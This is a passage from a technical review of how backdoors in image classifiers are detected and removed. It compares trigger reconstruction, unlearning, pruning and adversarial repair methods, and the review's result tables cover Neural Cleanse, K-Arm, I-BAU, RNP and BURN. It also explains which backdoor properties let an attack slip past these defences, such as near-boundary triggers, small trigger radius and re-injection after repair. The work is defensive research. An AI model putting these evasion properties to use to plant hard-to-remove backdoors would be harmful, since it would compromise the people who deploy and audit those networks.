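Tang and colleagues give two explanations for K-Arm's failure on it. In discussing the test results, they group it with the waves and the mixtures as a trigger too widespread for K-Arm. In their theoretical section, they say K-Arm failed because the backdoored and clean models gave similar outputs, even though the trigger was as small as K-Arm requires. Both explanations may be right, but the comparison between attacks can't distinguish their effects.

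Another test by Tang and colleagues has the same difficulty. They ran the detectors on IMC, an earlier attack that also uses adversarial perturbations as triggers. K-Arm correctly identified 89.5% of the IMC and clean models, 30 percentage points more than for the near-boundary backdoor. But the IMC trigger was an opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the kind K-Arm looks for, and they don't report its backdoor distance.

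The experiment with nine distances comes closest to keeping the trigger's form constant, but it measures detectability by whichever of SCAn and K-Arm did better, so the increase could have come from SCAn alone. A more direct test would use one small patch and vary only how confidently the backdoored and clean models classify images containing it. If K-Arm did much worse when both models were unsure, closeness to the boundary would be the likely cause.

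### Missing the backdoor and missing its trigger

Even if closeness to the boundary caused K-Arm's errors, the reconstructed triggers might still have been useful. The 59% accuracy is how often K-Arm correctly classified a model as backdoored or clean. Tang and colleagues don't report the ASR of the patterns it found, how closely those patterns matched the real triggers, or how often K-Arm identified the right pair of classes.

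In the traffic-sign networks with many infected classes, the outlier test of *Neural Cleanse* became unreliable, but reconstruction still worked. Every infected class had a smaller mask than every uninfected one, and when Wang and colleagues inspected the reconstructed patterns by eye, they resembled the original triggers. The test still worked with 3 of 10 classes infected for handwritten digits, and with 375 of 1,283 for the YouTube faces.

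A large trigger can also defeat the test. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. The reconstructed mask grew with it, and once the square was larger than 14 by 14, the mask was no longer unusually small. They could detect triggers that covered up to 39% of a picture in the YouTube face network, but only 18% for handwritten digits, where changing one class into another takes fewer pixels.

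A defender can also repair the model without any detection. Wang and colleagues infected all 43 sign classes and showed that fine-tuning on the pattern for every class lowers the ASR even if the test can't identify the infected classes. This is harder for the backdoors that Tang and colleagues studied, because each affects only one source class. A defender would need a pattern for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 patterns even for CIFAR-10.

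Detection scores can overstate as well as understate how well a defender could reconstruct the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that search methods often identify the right target class but return a pattern that looks little like the original trigger. Detection scores are therefore a weak basis for predicting how well a repair would work.

### Patterns that also fool a clean model

A more specific reason to expect poor reconstructions near the boundary is that the usual search minimises cross-entropy, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class. If the real trigger gives the target class a probability of 55%, the cross-entropy is 0.60. A pattern that raises the probability to 99% reduces the cross-entropy to 0.01, so the search will return that pattern instead of the attacker's trigger unless it needs a much larger mask.

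Suppose the real trigger gives the target class, "speed limit 50", a 55% probability in the backdoored model and 45% in a clean one. The target's score is then 0.2 above the score for "stop" in the backdoored model and 0.2 below it in the clean model. Now suppose the search finds a further change to the picture that raises the target's score by 2 relative to "stop" in both models. The target's probability rises to 90% in the backdoored model and 86% in the clean one.

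The search has found a very effective pattern, but it works on both the clean and backdoored models and depends little on the backdoor. A search on the clean model would find a pattern of about the same size, so the mask's size gives no reason to suspect the backdoored model. The pattern also doesn't have to look like the real trigger or activate the same neurons. The example assumes that a small pattern of this kind exists. Adversarial examples make this plausible, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the patterns K-Arm returned also work on clean models.

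Patterns of this kind may also be harder to unlearn. *EX-RAY* (2021), a paper on telling backdoors from natural features, compares a backdoored and a clean model with ten classes each. In the backdoored model, the attacker's trigger turned class 1 into class 0. The smallest pattern that could do this had a size of 21 before unlearning and 106 after, which was above the average for all pairs of classes. In the clean model, a natural pattern of size 24 turned class 3 into class 5. Unlearning raised the size only to 59, still one of the smallest in that model.

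One likely reason is that the natural pattern resembles something the network needs to recognise class 5, so training can't remove the response to the pattern without harming ordinary classification. If a near-boundary backdoor relies partly on such features, unlearning could be weak even with an accurate trigger. Tang and colleagues do not make this argument, and one model of each kind is little evidence for it.

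### Unlearning experiments in the follow-up

Zhu and colleagues measured a different kind of closeness to the boundary. Their "trigger effective radius" is the smallest change to the trigger area of a picture that makes the backdoored network give a different label, averaged over many pictures. A small radius means that the backdoor works only if the trigger is almost exactly right. Across ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, those with a smaller radius tended to be harder to detect with *Neural Cleanse*, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detectability ($r^2 = 0.60$).

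They attribute this to how gradient descent works. Far from the exact trigger, the network's output doesn't indicate which direction to search. Close to the trigger, the output changes so steeply that a normal step can jump past it. The search therefore needs many more starting points and much smaller steps, and it may settle on another pattern.

This explanation does not apply to near-boundary backdoors. If a small alteration moves the output from almost 100% for the target class to another label, the output must change steeply. A network that starts at 55% can switch labels with a more gradual change. Zhu and colleagues say that they assume nearly full confidence and that a low-confidence backdoor need not have a steep slope.

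Their experiments show what happens to the repair when the search fails. They compared ordinary patch backdoors with versions that had a smaller radius, and reconstructed a trigger with each of four search methods. They then took a clean sample, 10% of the training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a tenth of it, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the network. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Overlap compares the reconstructed mask with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. TABOR and Pixel are search methods of the same general type as *Neural Cleanse*.

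| Search method | Patch | Mask overlap | ASR of reconstructed trigger on a clean model | Drop in real trigger's ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.05% | 80.1 points |
| Neural Cleanse | Small radius | 0.00 | 88.8% | 2.2 points |
| TABOR | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.04% | 97.5 points |
| TABOR | Small radius | 0.00 | 88.2% | 1.5 points |
| K-Arm | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.03% | 94.6 points |
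| K-Arm | Small radius | 0.00 | 49.3% | 22.5 points |
| Pixel | Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.07% | 96.2 points |
| Pixel | Small radius | 0.05 | 12.2% | 58.6 points |

After repair with *Neural Cleanse*, the ordinary patch had an ASR of 11.1% and the small-radius patch had an ASR of 87.2%. For the small-radius patch, the search had returned a pattern that worked almost as well on a clean model, so training the network to ignore it barely affected the backdoor. Pixel did much better on the same kind of backdoor. Its patterns rarely worked on a clean model, and its repairs lowered the ASR by 58.6 points. The failure therefore depended on both the search method and the backdoor.

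These results support the claim that a failed trigger search leads to failed unlearning, at least for confident backdoors. Zhu and colleagues don't report unlearning with the real trigger for comparison, so the small-radius backdoors may also have been harder to unlearn for other reasons.

Another of Zhu and colleagues' attacks is slightly closer to the case that Tang and colleagues had in mind. The label-smoothed attack trains the network on softened target labels, which usually makes predictions less confident. When the radius was not reduced, repairs with the four search methods lowered the attack's ASR by only 1.5 to 19.1 points across three image collections. On CIFAR-10, between 21% and 33% of pictures with the reconstructed triggers also fooled a clean model. These results would follow from the argument if the backdoor had low confidence. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the network's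 confidence, and nothing suggests that these pictures would be close to a clean model's decision boundary. Even if the backdoor did have low confidence, something else may have made the search fail.

### How accurate the reconstruction has to be

Tang and colleagues assume without argument that unlearning needs a good reconstruction. *Isolate Trigger* cites earlier work in which unlearning brought the ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers, provided the defender knew the target class.

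A near-boundary backdoor may also be removable with a less accurate reconstruction than an ordinary one. Suppose that fine-tuning on a poor copy of the trigger lowers the target's score on the real trigger by 1 relative to "stop". An ordinary backdoor that gives the target class a probability of 99% starts with a lead of 4.6. The repair reduces that lead to 3.6, or a probability of 97%, so the ASR hardly changes. A near-boundary backdoor that gives the target class 55% starts with a lead of only 0.2. The same repair lowers its probability to 31%, so the picture gets its correct label again. Even a backdoor at 67%, with a lead of 0.7, would fail. Tang and colleagues do not consider this effect, which works against their conclusion.

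## Whether an accurate trigger is necessary, and whether it is sufficient

If unlearning works with a rough copy of the trigger, a backdoor could be easy to remove even when its trigger is hard to reconstruct. Tang and colleagues' argument would then be much weaker. Even the attacker's exact trigger may not be enough, since fine-tuning on it could leave part of the backdoor in place.

One could test how much the reconstructed trigger's accuracy matters by taking a single backdoored network, making the reconstruction worse in steps, and measuring the real trigger's ASR after each repair. The published experiments are less direct, since most compare complete methods, which can differ in their fine-tuning as well as in their triggers.

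### Three search methods on the same backdoors

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) compares repair methods on CIFAR-10 networks with eight kinds of planted backdoor. The researchers repaired each network with triggers from *Neural Cleanse* and two other search methods, DeepInspect and TABOR. The defender had 5,000 clean pictures. The table shows the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR). The last column is for fine-pruning, which uses no trigger. It switches off neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the network on clean pictures.

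| Trigger | Before | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.3% | 8.8% | 48.5% | 8.1% | 96.7% |
| Blended image | 99.8% | 34.0% | 52.6% | 21.3% | 89.8% |
| L0 inv (nearly invisible) | 100% | 8.8% | 29.1% | 8.2% | 100% |
| L2 inv (nearly invisible) | 100% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 98.9% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.2% | 46.9% | 61.8% | 45.9% | 9.4% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 7.1% | 99.5% |
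| Trojan Attack, watermark | 100% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Each class becomes the next | 85.0% | 82.9% | 56.4% | none found | 66.5% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an ASR of about 10%, so a value between 6% and 12% means the trigger has stopped working. Whether this happened often depended on the search method. On the patch, *Neural Cleanse* and TABOR succeeded while DeepInspect left an ASR of 48.5%, and on the watermark only TABOR failed. The backdoor is the same within each row, so the most likely cause is a worse reconstruction. The table doesn't measure trigger fidelity, so we can't tell from it how much worse a reconstruction had to be for unlearning to fail.

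All three methods did poorly on the blended image and the smooth pattern. Xu and colleagues found that *Neural Cleanse* identified the target class in every trial with this kind of blended trigger, so misidentifying the class was probably not the problem with the blended image. Knowing the target class is therefore not enough for a complete repair. The imperfect triggers still helped, reducing the ASR to between 21% and 53%, compared with 90% after fine-pruning. Fine-pruning removed the smooth-pattern backdoor without a reconstructed trigger, so a better reconstruction might not have been needed in that case.

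The backdoor in the last row has no single target class, because its trigger makes the network label each picture as the class after its true one. TABOR found no trigger, so there was nothing to unlearn. *Neural Cleanse* returned a pattern, but fine-tuning on it lowered the ASR by only two percentage points. Only the *Neural Cleanse* result is therefore evidence about unlearning with a poor trigger.

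### When the detector flags nothing

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, studied a trigger that covers the whole picture and contains features typical of the target class. When they ran *Neural Cleanse* on a CIFAR-10 network with an ASR of 97.1%, it flagged none of the ten labels. No repair took place, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would have survived unlearning.

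Arazzi and Nocera tested that by supplying the target class to their own repair method, which searches for a mask and then trains only a small set of added weights. On three convolutional networks, the ASR fell from about 100% to 0.5%, 0.2% and 8.7%, and clean accuracy fell by two to five percentage points. On a vision transformer, the ASR fell to zero, but accuracy fell by 14 points.

This would be strong evidence that a reconstruction need not look like the real trigger, if the search did return a small patch for a trigger that covers the whole picture. But the paper describes the masks in two incompatible ways. Its appendix reports that the search found a pattern of about 30 to 50 pixels, out of 1,024, for every class, while the main text describes every mask as large and diffuse. Arazzi and Nocera's method fine-tunes on clean pictures alone when the mask is diffuse, so if the main text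 is right, the reconstructed trigger played no part in the repair.

A defender who doesn't know the target class could repair every class. This did little harm in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, but Arazzi and Nocera found that repairing all ten classes lowered clean accuracy by 17.4 points for an ordinary patch, compared with 0.1 points for repairing the target class alone. For the *NARCISSUS* trigger on one network, clean accuracy fell by 13.4 points and the ASR was still 100%. They trained only about 8,000 to 16,000 weights in most networks, which may be too few for a network to learn to ignore ten patterns at once. Fine-tuning the whole network might work better.

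They also tried four candidate target classes, one at a time, on another network with this backdoor. Unlearning with the true target class lowered the ASR by 54 points, while unlearning with any of the other three did not lower it. The class therefore has to be right, even if the pattern can be rough. A real defender couldn't run this comparison, because it requires the attacker's trigger.

Zeng and colleagues expected that removing their trigger by any method would reduce accuracy, because the trigger shares features with the target class. The losses of two to five points are smaller than this suggests, but Arazzi and Nocera report losses of 18 to 76 points for methods that changed the whole network.

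### Compact and diffuse reconstructions

Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the reconstructed trigger only if its mask is compact. Comparing success rates for compact and diffuse masks would show how much a usable trigger helps.

The paper does not report them, but it does report that the reconstruction was compact in about 71% of settings. Across all backdoors whose target class the method identified correctly, the average ASR after repair was 19.9% and the median was 9.7%. The average is higher mostly because repair failed badly on a few backdoors.

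A more detailed table covers 48 combinations of dataset, network and ordinary trigger. The ASR fell to single digits in only 19 of them, although Arazzi and Nocera say it did so in the large majority. The remaining ASR averages 22% for patches, 18% for blended images and 19% for warps. This is surprising if fidelity matters, because a mask and pattern can represent a patch exactly but cannot represent a warp.

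The type of network made a much larger difference. The average remaining ASR was 9% for ResNet-18 and 38% for DenseNet, both convolutional networks. Arazzi and Nocera attribute the worst results to cases in which the search returned a large mask. That would support the link between the accuracy of the reconstructed trigger and the success of the repair. However, the worst result for a patch, 74% on one DenseNet, is hard to explain this way, since a patch should be the easiest trigger to recover.

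All these figures are also somewhat optimistic, because after each repair Arazzi and Nocera kept the version of the network with the lowest ASR among those that had lost no more than five points of accuracy. A defender without the attacker's trigger could not make this choice.

### Repairs with the attacker's own trigger

A defender who catches an attack in progress can do better than a reconstructed trigger. Zhou and colleagues extracted the trigger from triggered pictures submitted to the network. They stamped it on two clean pictures per class, only 86 in total for the traffic-sign network, and fine-tuned the network for three epochs.

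Repair with the extracted trigger took fewer epochs and cut the ASR to zero on all three of their networks, whereas their 20-epoch repair with *Neural Cleanse* had left up to 7.6%. The two repairs used different training schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, but *Neural Cleanse* had the advantage of more epochs.

Zhou and colleagues then repaired traffic-sign networks using one to four genuine triggered pictures per class. They tested four other kinds of trigger: blended images, warps, waves and triggers that change with each picture. The ASR fell from at least 98% to zero in every case. Clean accuracy barely changed, except with the blended image, where it fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. Evidently, even triggers that are hard to reconstruct can be unlearned without much difficulty once the defender has good examples of them.

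The features inside the network may matter more than the pixels. FeatureRE searches for a small group of backdoor features and disables them by reversing the sign of their activations, without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this on photo filters, warps and triggers that change with each picture. The average ASR fell from 96.8% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. They needed ten clean pictures per class. However, Xu and colleagues found in their comparison that FeatureRE often identifies the wrong target class for warps, and reversing the wrong features would be unlikely to remove the backdoor.

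### Other patterns after a successful repair

Abad and colleagues asked whether a network is safe once the attacker's trigger no longer works. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using patches, blended images, warps and triggers that change with each picture. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Researchers assumed the best case for trigger-guided unlearning, in which the defender has the exact trigger. They stamped it on a tenth of the images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for five epochs. The attack success rate fell close to chance for every kind of trigger except the one that changes with each image. They then tested faint patterns that were calculated separately for each image and differed from the original trigger. Many of these still made the model classify images as the target class.

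The exception conflicts with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who removed such a trigger completely. Their traffic-sign task may have been easier. The two groups also used different trigger generators, and the triggers used by Abad and colleagues distorted the pictures heavily. If a trigger hides most of a picture's content, a network may fail to recover the correct label even after it has unlearned the backdoor's target.

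Abad and colleagues also tested two repairs that don't need the trigger. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a second network. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: other patterns | NAD: original trigger | NAD: other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
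| Blended image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Seven of these eight repairs succeeded almost completely on the usual test, which uses only the original trigger. But other patterns still sent between 63% and 87% of pictures to the target class. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs stopped the original trigger from working but did not remove the backdoor.

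The size of the patterns affects how worrying this is. Before the repairs, patterns that changed each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels worked on 92% to 100% of pictures in these networks. The paper uses a default limit of 8 levels but doesn't state which limit applies to the repaired networks. If it was 32, the repairs also made the other patterns somewhat less effective.

### The missing test on clean networks

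The patterns are a kind of adversarial example, and a faint change to the input can often make a network with no backdoor predict a chosen label. A success rate of 80% on a repaired network is therefore evidence of a remaining backdoor only if the rate on a comparable clean network is much lower. The paper does not report the clean network's rate in its main text or appendix.

Abad and colleagues tested clean networks on pictures with the original triggers, and the networks assigned them to the target class about as often as chance. This confirms that the original triggers need a backdoor to work, but it doesn't show the same for the other patterns.

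Abad and colleagues accept that a pattern selected only for reaching the target class might exploit an ordinary weakness in the network instead of the backdoor. As evidence that their patterns use the backdoor, they show that the patterns and the original trigger move the network's internal features in the same direction, $d$. Two facts weaken this evidence. First, the target class's score is a weighted sum of those features, and they found that its weights have a large component along $d$. A pattern that raises this score will therefore tend to move the features along $d$, whether or not it uses the backdoor. Second, they selected the patterns partly for moving the features in this direction, so the match is not an independent check.

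Some of their other results suggest that having a working backdoor doesn't determine how well faint patterns work. On CIFAR-10, patterns limited to 8 brightness levels and selected only for reaching the target class worked on 97% to 99% of pictures in the ResNet-18 networks whose trigger was a patch, a blended image or a warp. In the network whose trigger changes with each picture, they worked on only 22%, although that backdoor had an ASR of 88%.

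Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on the alternative patterns with correct labels, then searched for new patterns. On CIFAR-10, the new patterns still worked on 95% to 99% of pictures for the patch, blended and warp backdoors, even at the limit of 8 levels. They attribute this to the rest of the backdoor staying intact when one pattern is unlearned. But a clean network fine-tuned on a fixed batch of adversarial examples would probably also remain open to new adversarial examples.

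The missing control would repeat the search on clean networks of the same type, with the same target class and limit on pixel changes. Ideally, those networks would also have gone through the same fine-tuning. If the patterns found in the clean networks also worked on about 80% of pictures, the repaired networks would be no more vulnerable than normal ones. If they worked on only 20%, most of the vulnerability would come from the backdoor or its repair. It would also help to search for patterns that target other classes in the repaired network, since a leftover backdoor should make its own target class unusually easy to reach.

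Even if the backdoor remains, these patterns are less convenient for an attacker than the original trigger. Anyone can put a white square on a stop sign, and the same square works on every sign. Abad and colleagues calculated each pattern for one picture and one network, and left the search for a universal alternative to future work.

### Putting a similar backdoor back

*Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* (2025) reports that networks repaired by existing unlearning methods remain vulnerable to re-injection, in which an attacker inserts a similar backdoor again. It attributes this to parts of the original shortcut that remain in the network after unlearning and to "label transferability", which it addresses by separating the labels of poisoned pictures from those of ordinary ones.

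The proposed remedy adds a "shadow class" to the network and redirects triggered pictures to it. The defender then prunes that class, intending to cut off the shortcut. Ordinary trigger-guided unlearning instead sends triggered pictures back to their correct classes and may leave the shortcut's parts available for reuse.

Re-injection matters most to someone who continues to train the repaired network on outside data. A repaired network has a special weakness only if restoring the old backdoor takes less effort than planting a new one in a clean network. Planting a new one can be easy, since Zeng and colleagues needed only 25 poisoned pictures in a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000.

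### How accurate the trigger needs to be

Unlearning needs a reconstructed trigger that leads to the correct target class and works through the backdoor. The reconstruction doesn't have to look like the real trigger, as the removal of the warp in the CLIP experiments shows. But a pattern that works almost as well on a clean network is of little use, as in the small-radius experiments with *Neural Cleanse*.

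Accuracy beyond that point seems to make the repair more complete and reduce the training it needs. For some backdoors, the trigger's accuracy makes no difference because fine-tuning or pruning with clean pictures is enough to remove them. Even unlearning with the exact trigger doesn't guarantee that other patterns will fail or that an attacker can't restore the backdoor, although the evidence for both problems doesn't include a comparison with clean networks.

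The outcome for near-boundary backdoors therefore depends on whether the search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor. None of these experiments tested a backdoor known to be near-boundary.

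## Removing a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger

If backdoors near the decision boundary cause the search for a trigger to go wrong, as Tang and colleagues expect, the natural alternative would be "blind" unlearning, which repairs the model without searching for the trigger. But they predict that blind unlearning also becomes less effective near the boundary, for reasons unrelated to trigger inversion. Most blind methods need only clean images, while a few need the poisoned training set.

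### Further training on clean pictures

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures left the white-square backdoors in *Neural Cleanse* almost intact. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method from 2023, starts each step by finding the small change to the weights that would most raise the loss on clean pictures. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Training therefore favours weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly.

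Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested FT-SAM and eight other repair methods on the same networks. The defender had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the ASR of a patch trigger from 100% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point, but on traffic signs the patch's ASR was still 100%.

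Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean pictures. The other copy, the student, trains on clean pictures with an extra penalty for differences between its internal activations and the teacher's. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, NAD reduced the ASR to about 13% or less for six of seven triggers on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 43% and 79%.

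On traffic signs, clean accuracy after NAD was between 10% and 48%. NAD's default recipe mirrors some training pictures at random, which is harmless for a picture of a dog but turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. A recipe without mirroring might have done much better, so these results partly reflect the recipe rather than the distillation.

### Switching off suspect neurons

Fine-pruning switches off neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) instead disturbs the neurons to raise the loss on clean pictures, then switches off those most sensitive to the disturbance. BAN also searches for a harmful disturbance of the neurons, but it keeps them all and fine-tunes the network to label clean pictures correctly despite the disturbance. As the earlier tests with other patterns showed, a low ASR for the original trigger after BAN does not prove that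 the backdoor is gone.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, find suspect neurons by damaging the network and then partly restoring it. The method, RNP, needs few clean pictures, 500 in the case of CIFAR-10. It solves two problems in turn:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,L(f(x;\theta),y), \qquad m^* = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\; \mathbb{E}\,L(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y)$$

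The first step is gradient ascent on clean pictures with their correct labels, continued until the network's accuracy on them is close to chance. Clean pictures hardly activate the backdoor neurons, so this step mostly destroys the network's ability to classify clean pictures. The damaged network then tends to assign every clean picture to the attacker's target class, so the defender can identify that class.

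In the second step, the defender keeps the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ fixed and learns one number between 0 and 1 for each filter, a group of weights that detects one local pattern. Each number starts at 1. Filters whose numbers fall close to 0 are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and the defender removes them from the original, undamaged network.

Li and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the network reusing backdoor neurons to make up for the ordinary features it has lost. A simpler explanation is that the damaged network labels everything as the target class, so turning down the filters responsible for that label is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

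In one network with a patch backdoor, RNP cut the ASR from 100% to 0.20% by removing 41 neurons, with no significant loss of clean accuracy. It did better than ANP against 9 of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues got worse results with RNP. It worked on two of their six CIFAR-10 backdoors, but the other four still had an ASR between 88% and 99.9%. On their larger network, it lowered average clean accuracy from 92% to 58%. These results could be partly due to a poor choice of threshold for how many filters to remove.

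Pruning works best when the backdoor and ordinary features use separate neurons. Li and colleagues found that ANP failed on attacks that entangle the two. A near-boundary backdoor that relies partly on ordinary features would probably be hard to prune for the same reason, though neither group tested one.

### Training against the worst pattern

I-BAU, the method that *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* introduced, does search for a pattern, but it doesn't try to recover the attacker's. Its objective is

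$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner part looks for one pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that does the most damage when added to every clean picture. The outer part changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce that damage. Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, has a similar form but computes a separate $\delta$ for each picture.

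The inner search moves the model's predictions away from the correct labels without needing a candidate target class. I-BAU therefore skips the label-by-label scan and outlier test of *Neural Cleanse* and can handle an attack with many target classes. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* treats trigger-guided unlearning as a special case of the same objective in which the inner and outer problems are solved separately.

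A low value of the objective would protect against both weak and strong backdoors. Suppose training reduces the worst-case average loss to 0.07. If the network mislabels a picture, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so the loss on that picture is at least 0.69. No single pattern within the size limit can then make the network mislabel more than about a tenth of the pictures. This limit holds whether the network gives the wrong label a probability of 51% or 99%, so it also applies to near-boundary triggers.

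However, the argument holds only if the inner search finds the true maximum and the attacker adds the same pattern to every picture. But the near-boundary trigger of Tang and colleagues can vary from picture to picture. Its size is less of an obstacle. Its average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 3.13, well within I-BAU's limit of 10 if both papers measured pixels on the same scale.

The simplest way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst pattern and training against it. I-BAU's inventors tried this with an existing search for universal patterns. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, and varied a lot between 20 runs. One weakness of plain alternation is that it ignores how the worst pattern changes when the weights do. Writing $H$ for the average loss and $\delta(\theta)$ for the pattern the search returns, the full gradient is

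$$\nabla_\theta\, H(\delta(\theta),\theta) = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}.$$

Plain alternation uses only the first term. The second term measures how the loss changes because the pattern moves. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero and the second term vanishes, so it matters only because real searches stop before reaching that maximum. But the formula I-BAU uses for $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ is exact only where $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero, so the second term is approximate wherever it has any effect.

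I-BAU usually brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% in a single round, which took 6.8 seconds on average on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. The final ASR for single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10 was between 3.4% and 18.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. I-BAU differs from the erratic version in its inner search as well as in the extra term, so the term may not account for all of its stability.

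Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), a successor from 2023, goes back to computing a separate perturbation for each picture. It searches for perturbations that cause the original backdoored network and the one under repair to give the same wrong answer. It then trains the network under repair to give the correct label, or at least not the same wrong one as the original. Because its perturbations can vary between pictures, SAU is a better match than I-BAU for triggers that also vary between pictures.

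### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues propose a method between blind and trigger-guided unlearning. It doesn't reconstruct the trigger, but it does reconstruct what the trigger does to the features in the last layer before the class scores. For each class $k$, it finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean picture into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top\big(\phi(x_i)+s_k\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } j \neq k \text{ and all } i.$$

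Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the feature vector of clean image $x_i$, and $w_k$ are the weights that turn features into the score for class $k$. Each condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as one competing class on one image, ignoring the constant terms in the scores. The problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, as it can when searching over pixels.

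The vector for the attacker's target class should be unusually short. The method subtracts the mean length from each vector's length and divides by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, it flags any class with a value below −2. The target classes in the six backdoored networks had values between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest value in a clean network was −1.48.

This test works poorly when there are several targets, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. With ten classes, the lowest value a single short vector can reach is −3, when the other nine have equal lengths. If two vectors are equally short, neither can fall below −2, however short they are, so the test would miss both.

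Once the defender has the vector $s_t$ for the target class, the repair minimises

$$\sum_i L(f(x_i),y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i L\big(g(\phi(x_i)+s_t),\,y_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the network's last layer. This is the loss of trigger-guided unlearning, except that the defender adds a vector to the features instead of stamping a pattern on the picture. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%.

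The search for $s_k$ could help with near-boundary backdoors because it requires only a tie, whereas the search in *Neural Cleanse* favours patterns that make the network more confident in the target class. But it has to reach that tie for pictures of every class, and the near-boundary backdoors of Tang and colleagues affect only one source class. Their target classes might not stand out unless the defender searched each pair of classes separately.

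### Repairs that use the poisoned training set

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned pictures in it. Networks learn a simple trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, so Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL, 2021) sets aside the small share of pictures with the lowest loss early in training. Later it applies gradient ascent to those pictures, so that the network unlearns the link between their content and their labels.

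*Burn* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses distance to the decision boundary instead. For each training picture, it computes the smallest change that gives the picture a different label. On CIFAR-10, the average change had an L2 norm of 0.57 for clean pictures and between 0.86 and 2.81 for poisoned ones, depending on which of seven triggers they carried. The change usually returned a poisoned picture to its original, correct label, as if it had cancelled the trigger.

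BURN first takes the 0.5% of pictures that lie farthest from the boundary, gives them these new labels and fine-tunes the network on them. It then repeats the selection 20 times with a score that combines two quantities:

$$S(x) = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{BD}(x) + \omega\,\mathrm{PD}(x)$$

BD is the picture's distance to the boundary in the original network, divided by the largest distance found. PD measures how much the repaired network's output on the picture differs from the original network's. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because this difference becomes more informative as the repair progresses. In each round, BURN relabels the highest-scoring pictures, at most 1% of the total, and treats the lowest-scoring 2.5% to 5% as clean.

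For a patch on CIFAR-100, the standard settings left an ASR of 2.5% and a clean accuracy of 64.4%. Relabelling twice as many pictures lowered the ASR only to 2.3% and reduced clean accuracy by another 1.6 points. In tests with a patch and a blended image, about 30 poisoned pictures with corrected labels were enough to remove the backdoor, so the repair doesn't need to find every poisoned picture.

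If a backdoor's triggered pictures lay near the decision boundary, small changes would switch their labels and they would get low scores, the opposite of what BURN assumes. BURN could then put them in the clean set with the attacker's label and train the network on them again. Su and colleagues say their method depends on detecting poisoned pictures accurately, but they don't test this case. ABL could also miss such pictures, because a picture that the network assigns to its training label with a probability of 55% has a loss of 0.60, which is unlikely to be among the lowest.

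However, neither method fits the situation that Tang and colleagues describe, in which the attacker controls the training and the defender gets the finished model. BURN assumes that the attacker can only tamper with the data and that the defender controls the training.

### The task-drift argument

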